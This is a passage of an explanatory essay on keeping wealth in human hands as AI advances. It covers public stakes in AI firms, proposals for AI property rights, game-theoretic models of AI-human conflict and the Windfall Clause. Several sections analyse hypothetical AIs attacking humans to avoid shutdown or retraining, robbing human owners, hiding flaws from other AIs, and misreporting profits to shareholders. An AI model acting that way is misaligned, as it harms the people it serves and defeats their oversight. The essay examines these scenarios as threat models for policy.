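Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that dilution would make AI a less attractive investment and that public directors might delay some projects. They expect returns on AI to be high enough to keep investors interested, and they consider the harms of AI worse than slower progress. They also argue that one law for all large AI companies would be more predictable than private deals with whoever is president. Predictability gives shareholders a good reason to prefer a fixed rule, but a weaker reason to accept a rate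 of 50%. A later Congress could also change the rate.

### Who could sell or redirect the public's shares

Sanders's bill would protect the fund mainly by protecting its commissioners. They would serve five-year terms, no more than four could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* compares the commission to the Federal Reserve. But since 2020 the Supreme Court has repeatedly sided with presidents against similar limits on dismissal, while treating the Federal Reserve as a special case. A president who could replace the commissioners at will would gain great influence over half the votes in every large AI company.

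The commissioners could sell the shares. The bill states that the yearly payout may not require a sale, but it does not forbid one. A 5% payout on $7 trillion would be $350 billion a year, and AI companies rarely pay dividends that could fund it. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, points out that a government which sells shares to raise revenue will eventually have none left. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the government could regularly sell shares from such a large stake without losing influence, but that is doubtful at a payout of 5%. If the fund received no dividends and sold 5% of its shares each year, its 50% stake would fall to about 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty. The fund could use its votes to press companies for dividends, but paying them would leave the companies with less money to invest.

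Nobody outside the government would have a right to the payout. The bill only authorizes the spending, so Congress would have to approve the money every year and could fund health care or housing instead of direct payments, or approve nothing. In Alaska, where legislators decide each year how much to pay residents from the state's oil fund, the payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

A later Congress could also repeal the whole act and use the shares for something else. The Takings Clause would not stop it, because the shares would already belong to the government. A stake based on a contract between a company and the president would be even less secure. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that this administration or the next could undo such a deal without giving the public any say.

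One version of OpenAI's idea would give citizens stronger rights. Axios reports that the shares might go into "Trump accounts", investment accounts the government created for children. If the law made each child the owner, the shares would be private property, and a government that wanted them back would face the same constitutional obstacle as Sanders does now. Millions of families would also share a reason to resist a seizure, as England's bondholders did. But owners can sell, and in a few decades many of the shares could belong to richer investors, as most of the samurai's bonds did within a few years.

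## Whether AI systems would respect human property

The Takings Clause and the other legal protections for American shareholders work only because people carry out court orders. If AI systems came to run companies, banks and police forces, owners would depend on the AIs to honor their claims. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI developers, thinks AIs would be much more likely to honor human claims if they owned property themselves.

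In episode 48 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Assadi which AIs his proposal for AI property rights would cover. Assadi named AIs whose goals stay fairly constant from one task to the next, and he did not think the models of early 2026 qualified. Under his proposal, nobody could own such an AI. It could refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and, like humans, own shares, bonds or land.

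### Alaska and the fear of being next

Assadi's main example in *The case for AI property rights* is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. If the other 49 states seized it and divided it among their residents, each person would get roughly $3,000. Those states have enough votes to amend the Constitution, and they could easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because Americans care about Alaskans, but mostly because people everywhere else would worry that their own property might be seized next. They would work and invest less, and the 49 states would lose more than they had gained.

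He expects AIs with savings to reason the same way about humans. An AI that joined in robbing them would help set a precedent for strong coalitions to rob weak groups, and it might later belong to a weak group itself. This does not require AIs to like people or to share a human instinct for ownership. Assadi doubts this instinct exists, since many hunter-gatherers force their best hunters to share the meat.

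Alaska is an easy case because it holds less than 1% of American wealth. Humans will own nearly everything when AIs first become able to take it, so the gain from taking it will be far larger relative to the damage. Assadi also cites Russia's collapse under War Communism, but expropriating human owners who did no work would be more like expropriating the French bondholders, whose losses did not close any factories.

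Filan similarly argued that property rights encourage people to produce, so AIs could protect everyone who produces something and take from those who don't. Assadi replied by describing a hypothetical economy of weak, medium and strong AIs, all of which work and save. The weak AIs will eventually become obsolete and live on their savings, as the humans do, so they would oppose a rule that lets workers take from owners who don't work.

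Young people leave pensioners' savings alone for a similar reason, since they expect to grow old. But they also love their parents, and AIs might have no such feeling for humans.

### What the argument requires

Filan doubted that every AI would expect to become obsolete. Engineers can inspect an AI's internal workings and could design it for easy upgrades, so an old AI might become a new one. Assadi replied that humans might be upgradable too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan thought this would be harder, because brains did not evolve to be upgraded.

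Assadi and Filan also considered an economy in which the best possible AIs do 60% of the work and have nothing to fear from better ones. Assadi thought these AIs might still leave humans alone, because the AIs doing the other 40% could respond to a seizure of human property by striking or demanding higher pay. Filan objected that the strong AIs could take the weak ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weak AIs might wreck the computers first, and that some simple jobs would always suit small models better.

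The argument fails if one AI can do everything by itself. Assadi gives a 5 to 10% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software while the supply of chips stays fixed. He expects most progress to be slower, with AIs joining the economy while they still need people for some tasks. By the time human work is worthless, the AIs would have accumulated property under the existing rules.

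It also fails if AIs can coordinate perfectly. Assadi thinks they will coordinate better than humans but will still hide information from one another and struggle to commit themselves to future actions. For example, two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce an agreement, but one of them might hide a flaw in the third AI.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, predicts that AIs will overcome these difficulties. AIs might inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could verify their honesty. An AI could then confirm that its partner would rob humans but never AIs. The article compares this to farming, where neighbors who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer will steal from them.

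Assadi rejects comparisons between humans and animals, because a hen can't understand an offer or respect anyone else's property. People can do both, even if AIs use arrangements too complicated for them. He notes that a man selling ice cream on a beach may know nothing about Amazon's corporate structure, yet Amazon does not rob him. But Amazon answers to courts and police that it doesn't control, so the comparison is less informative about a world in which AIs run those institutions.

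Even if robbing humans would be a mistake for AIs, one of them might still try it. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of trying, and that the first success would make further thefts more likely. With 200 AIs deciding independently, the chance of at least one attempt is 63%. Assadi agreed that a chain reaction was possible, though other AIs might stop the thief to protect the system. He put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if governments adopt his proposal, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

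### What shareholders would give up

Under the proposal, AI companies could no longer own their most valuable products, so their owners would lose a great deal at the start. Filan asked why anyone would pay to build an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi suggested that companies could train AIs to want to hand over most of their pay, or that the law could give a company a fixed fraction of each AI's earnings.

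If companies can train an AI to give away its wages, they can probably also train it to leave human property alone. Filan thought this undermined the case for AI rights. Assadi answered that the first AIs may be easy to train, but later generations could drift from their makers' intentions. Property rights would then protect people after training had stopped doing so. A shareholder would give up part of a company's income today for protection that might matter only decades later.

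### Tasmania, the Cherokees and British India

Assadi argues that even much stronger groups have rarely taken everything from the people they conquered. He accepts Tasmania as the most plausible case in which the conquerors took everything and benefited from it. He says the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with and had never shared a property system with the settlers.

Britain began to colonize Tasmania in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. As sheep farms spread over their hunting grounds in the 1820s, war broke out, killing more than 200 colonists and many more Aboriginal people. But negotiation was possible, and from 1830 George Augustus Robinson, an agent of the colonial government, travelled around the island and persuaded most of the surviving groups to stop fighting.

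The government sent about 200 Aboriginal Tasmanians to Flinders Island, where most of them died, largely from respiratory disease. In 1846 some of the survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they had given up their country under an agreement with Robinson and the governor and had kept their side of it. The government had made its promises while Aboriginal Tasmanians could still attack farms, and it had little reason to keep those promises afterwards. Descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians number in the thousands today, and in 1995 Tasmania's parliament returned twelve areas of land to the Aboriginal community.

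The Cherokees come much closer to meeting Assadi's conditions. By the late 1820s they had farms, mills, a written constitution and treaties with the United States that guaranteed their land. Some owned plantations worked by slaves. Georgia wanted the land, particularly after prospectors found gold there, and extended its own laws over it. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that those laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery.

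President Andrew Jackson's government then made a treaty with a minority of Cherokee leaders, who gave up everything the nation held in the East for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. Most Cherokees rejected the treaty, but in 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 people to leave, and perhaps 4,000 died. In 1906 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $1.1 million, plus interest since 1838, to repay removal costs that the government had wrongly taken from the Cherokees' treaty money.

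Assadi considers the removal irrational as well as unjust. He contrasts it with Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy of encouraging Native Americans to take up intensive farming, so that they would need less land and could sell the rest. He argues that Jackson's broken promises made other tribes less willing to negotiate and the later wars more expensive. This is plausible, since the war to remove the Seminoles from Florida lasted seven years and cost at least $30 million.

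The contrast with Jefferson is weaker than Assadi suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would end Native American land titles there as soon as it could do so peacefully. A year later Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay it off.

The removal of Native Americans also weakens the argument about precedent. White Americans did not start to fear for their own farms, and Georgia enforced the deeds it gave to the winners of its land lottery. American law already treated Native American land as a separate kind of property, which its holders could sell only to the government. That distinction was clear to everyone, so settlers could take Native American land and still feel that their own was safe. A distinction between humans and AIs would be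 at least as clear.

British India is a better example for Assadi, because many Indian owners kept their property. In 1793 the East India Company, which then governed Bengal, recognized the province's landlords as owners and fixed their tax permanently. But it auctioned the estates of landlords who paid late, and perhaps a third of the land changed hands within about twenty years. In the 1840s and 1850s the Company also annexed several states whose princes had died without a natural heir, and took over Awadh, a longtime ally.

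Some of the rulers and landlords who had lost out joined the great rebellion of 1857. The British government responded the next year with a promise to respect the remaining princes' rights, and more than 500 princely states survived until independence in 1947. The British made this promise because they had learned that they needed the princes' help to govern, not because they feared setting a precedent. Independent India absorbed the states, sending its army into Hyderabad in 1948. Its constitution guaranteed the princes an income, but India abolished that income in 1971, much as Japan had ended the samurai's stipends once it no longer needed their services.

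The conquerors' own property did not become noticeably less secure in any of these cases. The weaker side kept the most property when it could still fight or help to govern, and idle human owners might be unable to do either.

### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for harm, but they expect trade to prevent conflict. They start from present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company would want to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differed from the company's. The AI would want to prevent this, and because the police and the government would help the company, the AI would have a reason to disable humans generally. The table gives the payoffs in their model.

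| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side also attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would prefer peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

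But courts can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were necessary. This holds only if the traders are very patient. If each side values a trade in the next round at d times one today, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace, but with one trade a week it could discount by only about 3%. The payoffs are invented, so the exact limits mean little, but an impatient AI might prefer to attack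 however long trade could last.

Even patient traders may fight, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs legal rights would help prevent this by signaling that humans intend to trade.

An AI gains from trading with humans only if they have something it wants. If it bought their land and computers, they would have only their work left to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this work could stay valuable even if AIs were better at everything. Suppose an AI can use an hour of chip time either to maintain its servers or to do research worth $1,000. It gains by paying a person $50 to do the maintenance, because that frees the hour for research and the person doesn't need chips to live. But if energy is the scarce input, keeping the person alive may take more energy than their work saves. Salib and Goldstein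 accept that the AI would then do better to seize the energy supply and let people starve.

Their model works even with a single AI, which is the case they assume, but it does not protect a shareholder whose work is worthless. Assadi's argument is meant to protect that shareholder, but it requires many AIs that worry about one another.

The threat of war could protect some human property even without trade. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both gain from a peaceful division that gives each more than that. If AIs instead had a 95% chance of winning and war would destroy only 5%, they could expect about 90% from fighting. The threat of war would then protect at most about 10% for humans, even if the law said that humans owned far more.

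AIs could also spend what they earn from trade on becoming powerful enough to attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny them the right to reproduce or improve themselves freely, and forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. They argue that regulators could enforce such bans more easily against an AI that owns property, because it would have something to lose.

### Law without shared values

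The economist Robin Hanson made a more general case for relying on law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares living among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so apart from prices and company, they should choose a country mainly by how well the locals keep theft and violence in check, and much less by the locals' other values. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably on their savings if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves.

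A reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that an AI that wanted above all to please people would be far better for them than one that only traded with them. But such an AI might not protect existing owners. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* notes that an AI with humanity's interests at heart might redistribute all wealth. Large shareholders could then be worse off than under an AI that obeyed the law but cared nothing for people.

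Hanson's condition that AIs use one law for everyone is the hardest to secure. The post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts with the incentive AIs would have to take a person's property whenever it is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus anything the person might produce with it. Its author had thought law would protect people only while AIs were about as weak as people, but later moved some way toward Hanson's view.

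Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for AIs to resist the temptation to take human property. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and require the human residents to obey decisions the mice make by running over a board. They predict that the humans would soon hold almost all the power, though nobody could say when or how.

The example is persuasive about who would run the city, but people can own property they don't control. Trustees manage property for small children, who can't supervise them, and most of the children eventually get their money. This works because a court can punish a dishonest trustee, and because the judges were once children. Human owners would need some AIs to judge other AIs, and those AIs would need a reason to do it.

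In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, AI researcher Jan Kulveit criticizes economists for assuming that the structure of society will change little. He says they usually let the numbers in their models change but keep the structure fixed. If he is right, the enforcement of property law is one thing they should stop taking for granted.

### Losing ground without theft

AIs could also obey every law and still leave human owners with very little. *Superintelligence and Law*, an article forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts to deal with one another and with people. The agents would then have a stake in the content of the law, and they might want different rules than human owners do.

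A land tax shows how a general rule could hurt human owners. Suppose a government taxes every plot at the full rent its most productive user would pay. If a data center would pay $50,000 a year to rent the land under a family's house, the family owes $50,000 a year in tax. If the family can't pay, it has to leave, and selling the land brings in almost nothing because any buyer would owe the same tax. The tax doesn't single out the family, just as the East India Company didn't single out the landlords whose estates it auctioned.

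Human voters could block such a tax while they controlled the legislature. But voters also have power between elections because governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AIs did all of that, officials could ignore human voters more easily. AI researchers use the term gradual disempowerment for a process in which people slowly lose control of institutions that no longer need them, without any AI seizing power. One commenter on *Give AIs a stake in the future* observes that groups seem rarely, if ever, to have kept their political power after losing all their economic power. Still, political power may fade more slowly than wages, which could give voters time to secure a lasting income.

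Owners might also be unable to tell what their property earned. Suppose an AI-run company takes in $120 million, and its only cost is computing power worth $20 million, bought from a supplier run by another AI. If the company pays the supplier $90 million, shareholders see a profit of $30 million instead of $100 million. A human auditor can catch this today by comparing prices elsewhere, but that becomes difficult for a new product that nobody else sells. Shareholders could hire an AI to check, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could tell an honest AI design from one that would cheat them.

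Existing owners could also fall behind the owners of newer kinds of capital. Before the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the land, which was the main form of capital, and largely controlled politics. They were in an excellent position to pay for factories and railways, and some did. But most of the new wealth went to industrialists, many of whom started small and reinvested their profits. In Britain, cheap American grain pushed down farm rents from the 1870s. The aristocracy lost most of its power over a century or two, in many countries without any general confiscation.

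Industrialists knew more than landowners about what a factory could earn on a particular site, so landowners could not charge them the full amount in rent. AIs could have the same advantage over human investors in industries that people don't understand. An index fund would help only partly, because it buys companies already on the stock market. If AIs start new companies and fund their growth from profits, much of the gain may come before an outsider can buy a share.

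Trammell and Patel expect the richest and most patient owners to end up with nearly everything. That requires their investments to grow at least as fast as the economy. The table tracks $100,000 over ten years in an economy that grows 20% a year. The last column gives the owner's final share of the economy as a percentage of their starting share.

| Yearly growth of wealth | Wealth after ten years | Share of the economy kept |
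|---|---|---|
| 5% | $163,000 | 26% |
| 10% | $259,000 | 42% |
| 15% | $405,000 | 65% |
| 20% | $619,000 | 100% |

At a 5% annual return, the owner's share falls by nearly three quarters over ten years, because (1.05/1.20)¹⁰ is about 0.26. The owner is still 63% richer, assuming stable prices, and can buy more of anything that AI has not made scarcer. Even if the owner earns 20%, spending five percentage points of the return each year leaves growth of 15%, and the share shrinks by about a third over ten years.

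Human property might be safer from seizure if it were a smaller share of total wealth, since AIs would gain less by taking it. If humans began with all the wealth and theirs grew at 5% a year in this economy, they would hold about 7% after twenty years. Their position would then be closer to that of the Alaskans, whose property is worth too little to justify the damage from seizing it. In the early years, though, humans would still own most of what an AI could want to take.

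## The Windfall Clause as a contract

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI company agrees, before it is rich, to give away part of any extremely large profits it later earns. A court has to be able to make the company pay, but the clause doesn't depend on a new law or on the goodwill of AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and the rest would go to humanity. Bostrom thought a company could promise this at almost no cost because it was so unlikely to reach the ceiling.

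### What a company would owe

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed this into a detailed proposal. It measures a company's yearly profit before income tax, including its subsidiaries' profits, as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rate rises in steps, as in an income tax. The table applies the paper's illustrative rates to a company that earns $3 trillion when world output is $120 trillion.

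| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Amount in this part | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,800 billion | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | nothing | nothing |

The company would owe $370.8 billion, or about 12.4% of its profit. If the money went equally to everyone alive, each person would get about $45 that year.

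Because the thresholds are fractions of world output, inflation would not erode the payment the way it eroded German bonds. They are also high enough to exempt almost every company. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned more than 0.1% of world output. Apple passed that level in 2025 with a pre-tax profit of about $133 billion, but the clause would have cost it less than $200 million.

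O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as a starting point and say they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause at all. They also sketch versions that use a company's market value, that pay in new shares, or that cap investors' returns, as OpenAI did at the time.

### Why a company might sign

The promise has a low expected cost while a windfall is distant and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onward. The expected cost, discounted at 10% a year, is about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

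In return, the company might more easily hire researchers who care about the effects of their work, and it might win goodwill from customers. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect governments to be less likely to expropriate a company whose profits their own citizens hope to share. One of their precedents is Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits. The independent Congo took over the company's mines two decades later.

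The expected cost of signing rises quickly as a windfall gets closer. For a company with a 50% chance of owing the same $488 billion a year, starting in five years, it would be about $1.4 trillion. The companies whose signatures would matter most therefore have the strongest reason to refuse, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the proposal can only succeed early.

Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so shareholders might object that the directors had given away too much. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked like reasonable pay at the time and brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax by 2013.

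### Who can make the company pay

The other party to the contract is a body that O'Keefe and colleagues call the distributor, which receives and spends the money. It could be a grant-making fund run by experts or a trust for every living person. If the distributor promises something in return, such as publicizing the company's donations, the agreement is an ordinary contract. Even without such a promise, many American courts enforce promises to charities more readily than other promises of gifts.

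If the company in the table reports its $3 trillion profit and refuses to pay, the distributor can sue for a definite sum, calculated from the company's accounts and the World Bank's estimate of world output. If the court agrees, it can order the seizure of bank accounts or data centers. Shareholders could ask the court to block the payment, but under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, they would normally have had to object within three years of signing.

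The people meant to benefit would usually have no right to sue the company themselves. If the distributor became corrupt or gave in to pressure, there might be nobody to enforce the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up several trusts in different countries, with a way to cut off any that were captured.

If the company becomes insolvent, the distributor has to claim any overdue payment as an unsecured creditor, behind lenders with security over the company's assets. A company is unlikely to fail in the year it earns a windfall, but it might fail earlier, after borrowing heavily to build data centers. An American bankruptcy court could let the company abandon the clause and sell its AI to a buyer who owed the distributor nothing. The distributor would then have a claim for damages against the insolvent company.

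If the company moved abroad, the contract would still bind it, but the distributor would have to enforce its judgment wherever the company kept its property, as Venezuela's creditors did. A government that had attracted the company might tell its courts not to help. The home government could also cancel the clause by law, as Congress cancelled the gold clauses in private contracts in 1933. Its motive would be to keep and tax money that the clause would send abroad.

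### Keeping profits below the threshold

A company would gain nothing by moving profits to a subsidiary, because the clause counts the whole group's profits. Paying dividends would not help either, since the clause counts profits before the company distributes them. O'Keefe and colleagues add that selling the AI for its full value would only bring the payment forward, because the sale price would count as profit.

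A sale is more dangerous before other people know what the AI is worth. Suppose the main shareholders expect one division to earn a windfall within a few years, while outsiders consider it ordinary. The company could transfer the division to a company that has not signed the clause, take shares in that company as payment, and distribute them to its own shareholders. The shareholders would still own the AI, and the original company's accounts might show only a small gain.

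Splitting the company could also reduce the payment. If the company in the table became three independent companies earning $1 trillion each, each would owe 1% of $880 billion. The total would fall from $370.8 billion to $26.4 billion, although the same shareholders could own all three. A careful contract could prevent this by binding the successors and adding their profits together. But competition could divide the profits in the same way among companies that had never been connected, and the total payment would then fall even if every contract worked as written.

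Reinvestment is harder to prohibit because it is often good business. Money spent on research generally reduces that year's profit, so another $1.8 trillion of research would cut the payment in the table to $10.8 billion. The company has no reason to waste money on research to avoid a 20% charge, but if it wants to grow anyway, it could put off large payments for many years by reinvesting. A clause based on market value would still apply, but it might require a company with no profits to pay cash.

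### The remedies problem in English law

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a study of seven legal systems that its author shelved in 2023, finds most of the clause's legal problems manageable in England. Of the exceptions, the author worries most about the lack of a useful remedy when a company breaks the contract before earning a windfall, for example by selling its AI.

Damages in English contract law are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. When the loss is a chance of future money, the court estimates that chance, but it ignores chances it considers speculative. Suppose the lost payments would have been worth $500 billion today if the windfall came, and the company's engineers privately put the odds at 40%. By that estimate, the distributor has lost $200 billion. A judge who puts the odds at 1% will award $5 billion, and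 one who finds the windfall too speculative will award nothing. The company may then do better by breaking the contract and paying the damages.

The court could instead order the company to keep its promise, but English judges do this at their discretion and normally only when money would be an inadequate remedy. They refuse if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an outsider who acted honestly. The distributor might therefore be unable to claim the AI if the company had agreed to sell it to an honest buyer.

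Drafters could reduce these risks in several ways:

- The distributor could make a small payment for the promise, which would at least allow a court to order performance.
- Experts named in advance could estimate the chance of a windfall in place of a judge, though the company would want skeptics on the panel.
- Both sides could agree in the contract that a windfall is not mere speculation. A court might strike this out as a penalty if it led to enormous damages.
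- The company could promise a special class of shares instead of cash. English courts are more willing to order the delivery of something the claimant cannot buy elsewhere.
- The contract could require notice before any transfer of the AI, giving the distributor time to ask a court to stop it.

These changes would not help much unless the distributor knew what the company had built. The distributor would need regular access to confidential research, which few AI companies would allow. American law may suit the clause better than English law, because it reads a duty of good faith into contracts, while English courts have often interpreted such duties narrowly even when the contract states them.

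English competition law creates a smaller risk. If many AI companies adopted the clause and publicly urged others to join, the regulator might treat this as an agreement to restrict competition, which would make the contracts void. The author considers this unlikely but notes that a company with a windfall might be willing to pay the fine to escape its promise.

### Bova, Müller and Harack's model

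Companies might also want a clause because it would make the race to build AI less dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines this with a model in which several companies compete to build transformative AI first. Each company has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the winner is the company with the highest capability minus safety level.

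The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster; otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a company minds losing to a rival. A company that is only slightly ahead has to cut safety to stay in front. When companies know one another's capabilities, a leader with a lead of *L* chooses a safety level of *L*/*e*, or 1 if *L* is larger than *e*. If *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.25, the chance of disaster is one half.

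Under the clause, the winner donates some or all of the prize. Companies care somewhat about the causes that receive it, so a donated prize is worth 1 − *w* to every company, whether it wins or loses. If the winner has to donate everything, winning is worth the same as losing, and no company gains by cutting safety.

In the main example, there are two companies, *e* is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 2. Before learning its capability, each company expects a payoff of about 0.58 without a clause. If the whole prize is pledged, it gets 1 − *w*, so it gains from joining if *w* is below about 0.42. With five companies, the race is more dangerous, the expected payoff without a clause falls to 0.33, and companies gain from joining if *w* is below 0.67. The clause takes effect only if every company signs, so an early signer does not fall behind rivals who stay out.

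Bova and colleagues assume that a winner who has signed will pay. They test whether companies would still want the clause after learning who is ahead, and conclude that companies would rarely want to leave. Under their own formula, however, the leader might often want to leave. Suppose *w* is 0.4 and both companies in the main example have pledged everything. The leader gets 0.6 with the clause. Without it, the leader's payoff equals its safety level, which is above 0.6 whenever its lead is more than 0.3. This happens in about 72% of random draws.

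In this example, the loser always prefers to keep the clause, but the winner has to pay. Once the winner has built its AI without a disaster, it would rather have the full prize than 0.6. In the model, companies therefore have a good reason to sign early, while they don't know who will win, but someone still has to hold the winner to the promise.

### A company stronger than the court

O'Keefe and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A company that owed large sums under the clause would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. It could outspend the distributor in court, use its AI to find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges, lawmakers and police.

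The Windfall Clause report suggests choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcement, and making the company pay the distributor's legal fees. The distributor could also own part of the company and have access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in a lawsuit. The report concedes that these measures cannot fully solve the problem and that the survival of the rule of law depends on much more than one contract.

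The company would owe legal fees and access to AI under the same contract, so if it were willing to break the rest, it could withhold them too. Its reasons for signing may also have disappeared by the time payment is due. O'Keefe and colleagues count it as an advantage that the company gets better recruitment and public goodwill years before it has to pay. But a company whose AI systems do its research no longer needs to attract researchers, and one that can defy its government has little use for goodwill. This reverses the oil companies' obsolescing bargain, because here the company gets what it needs first.

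The objection is weaker at the lower end of the payment schedule. The company in the table would earn $3 trillion, while the US government collects more than $5 trillion a year and has an army. An American court could probably make that company pay if the government supported the ruling. A company that earned more than 10% of world output, where the 50% rate begins, would be much harder to coerce.

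### What companies have promised instead

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, including OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 report. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, describes the clause as a "proposed mechanism". Jason, a product manager who wants to revive the idea, writes in the forum post *The Intelligence Dividend* that the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf since".

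AI companies have begun to offer shares instead. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) puts the stake at 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion in late November.

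If Anthropic made $3 trillion in profit, 5% of it would be $150 billion, much less than the $370.8 billion due under the clause. The 5% share would be larger if profit were below about $1.5 trillion. The fund already holds its shares, so it does not have to prove that a windfall has occurred. But it receives cash only if Anthropic pays dividends or the fund sells shares.

Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public in November. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the terms leave them free to change their minds. Stronger promises are possible, since the charity Founders Pledge has entrepreneurs sign a binding commitment to give away part of what they receive when they sell their companies.

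The Windfall Trust, which shares its name with one of the distributors sketched in the 2020 report, is working out who would hold and pay out the money. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the trust's assets would belong to all of humanity, and it would pay the poorest people first to create a steadily rising minimum income. The trust would give companies somewhere to send their windfall but would not force them to pay.

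Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues, as Assadi does, that AIs should own property, and suggests that governments could tax large fortunes, whether humans or AIs hold them. If AIs kept most of their earnings, a company's own profits might never reach the clause's thresholds, and people would have to rely on governments' ability to tax the AIs.

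## OpenAI's profit cap and its replacement

No company has signed the Windfall Clause, but OpenAI wrote a similar promise into its investors' contracts in 2019. The contracts capped how much each investor could earn and assigned everything above the caps to a nonprofit. OpenAI gave up this arrangement six years later, while it was still losing money, so the nonprofit never received a payment under it.

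### The 2019 structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. On 11 March that year they announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit.

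OpenAI (2019) called its structure a "capped-profit" company. It agreed in advance with each investor on a limit to their returns, which in the first round was 100 times the money invested. In an example from TechCrunch, the cap on a $10 million investment would take effect only after the investor had received $1 billion. Employees' returns were also capped, and any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

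Very few investments return 100 times their cost, so the first round's cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. Its founders had that case in mind. Co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that after such a success "all but a fraction is returned to the world". Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not own it. Both remarks appear in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

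Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the partnership, and only directors without one could vote on payouts to investors. Investors also signed a statement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. But OpenAI reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". It described itself as legally committed to the mission, and the cap was only one way of pursuing it.

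### From lower limits to no limits

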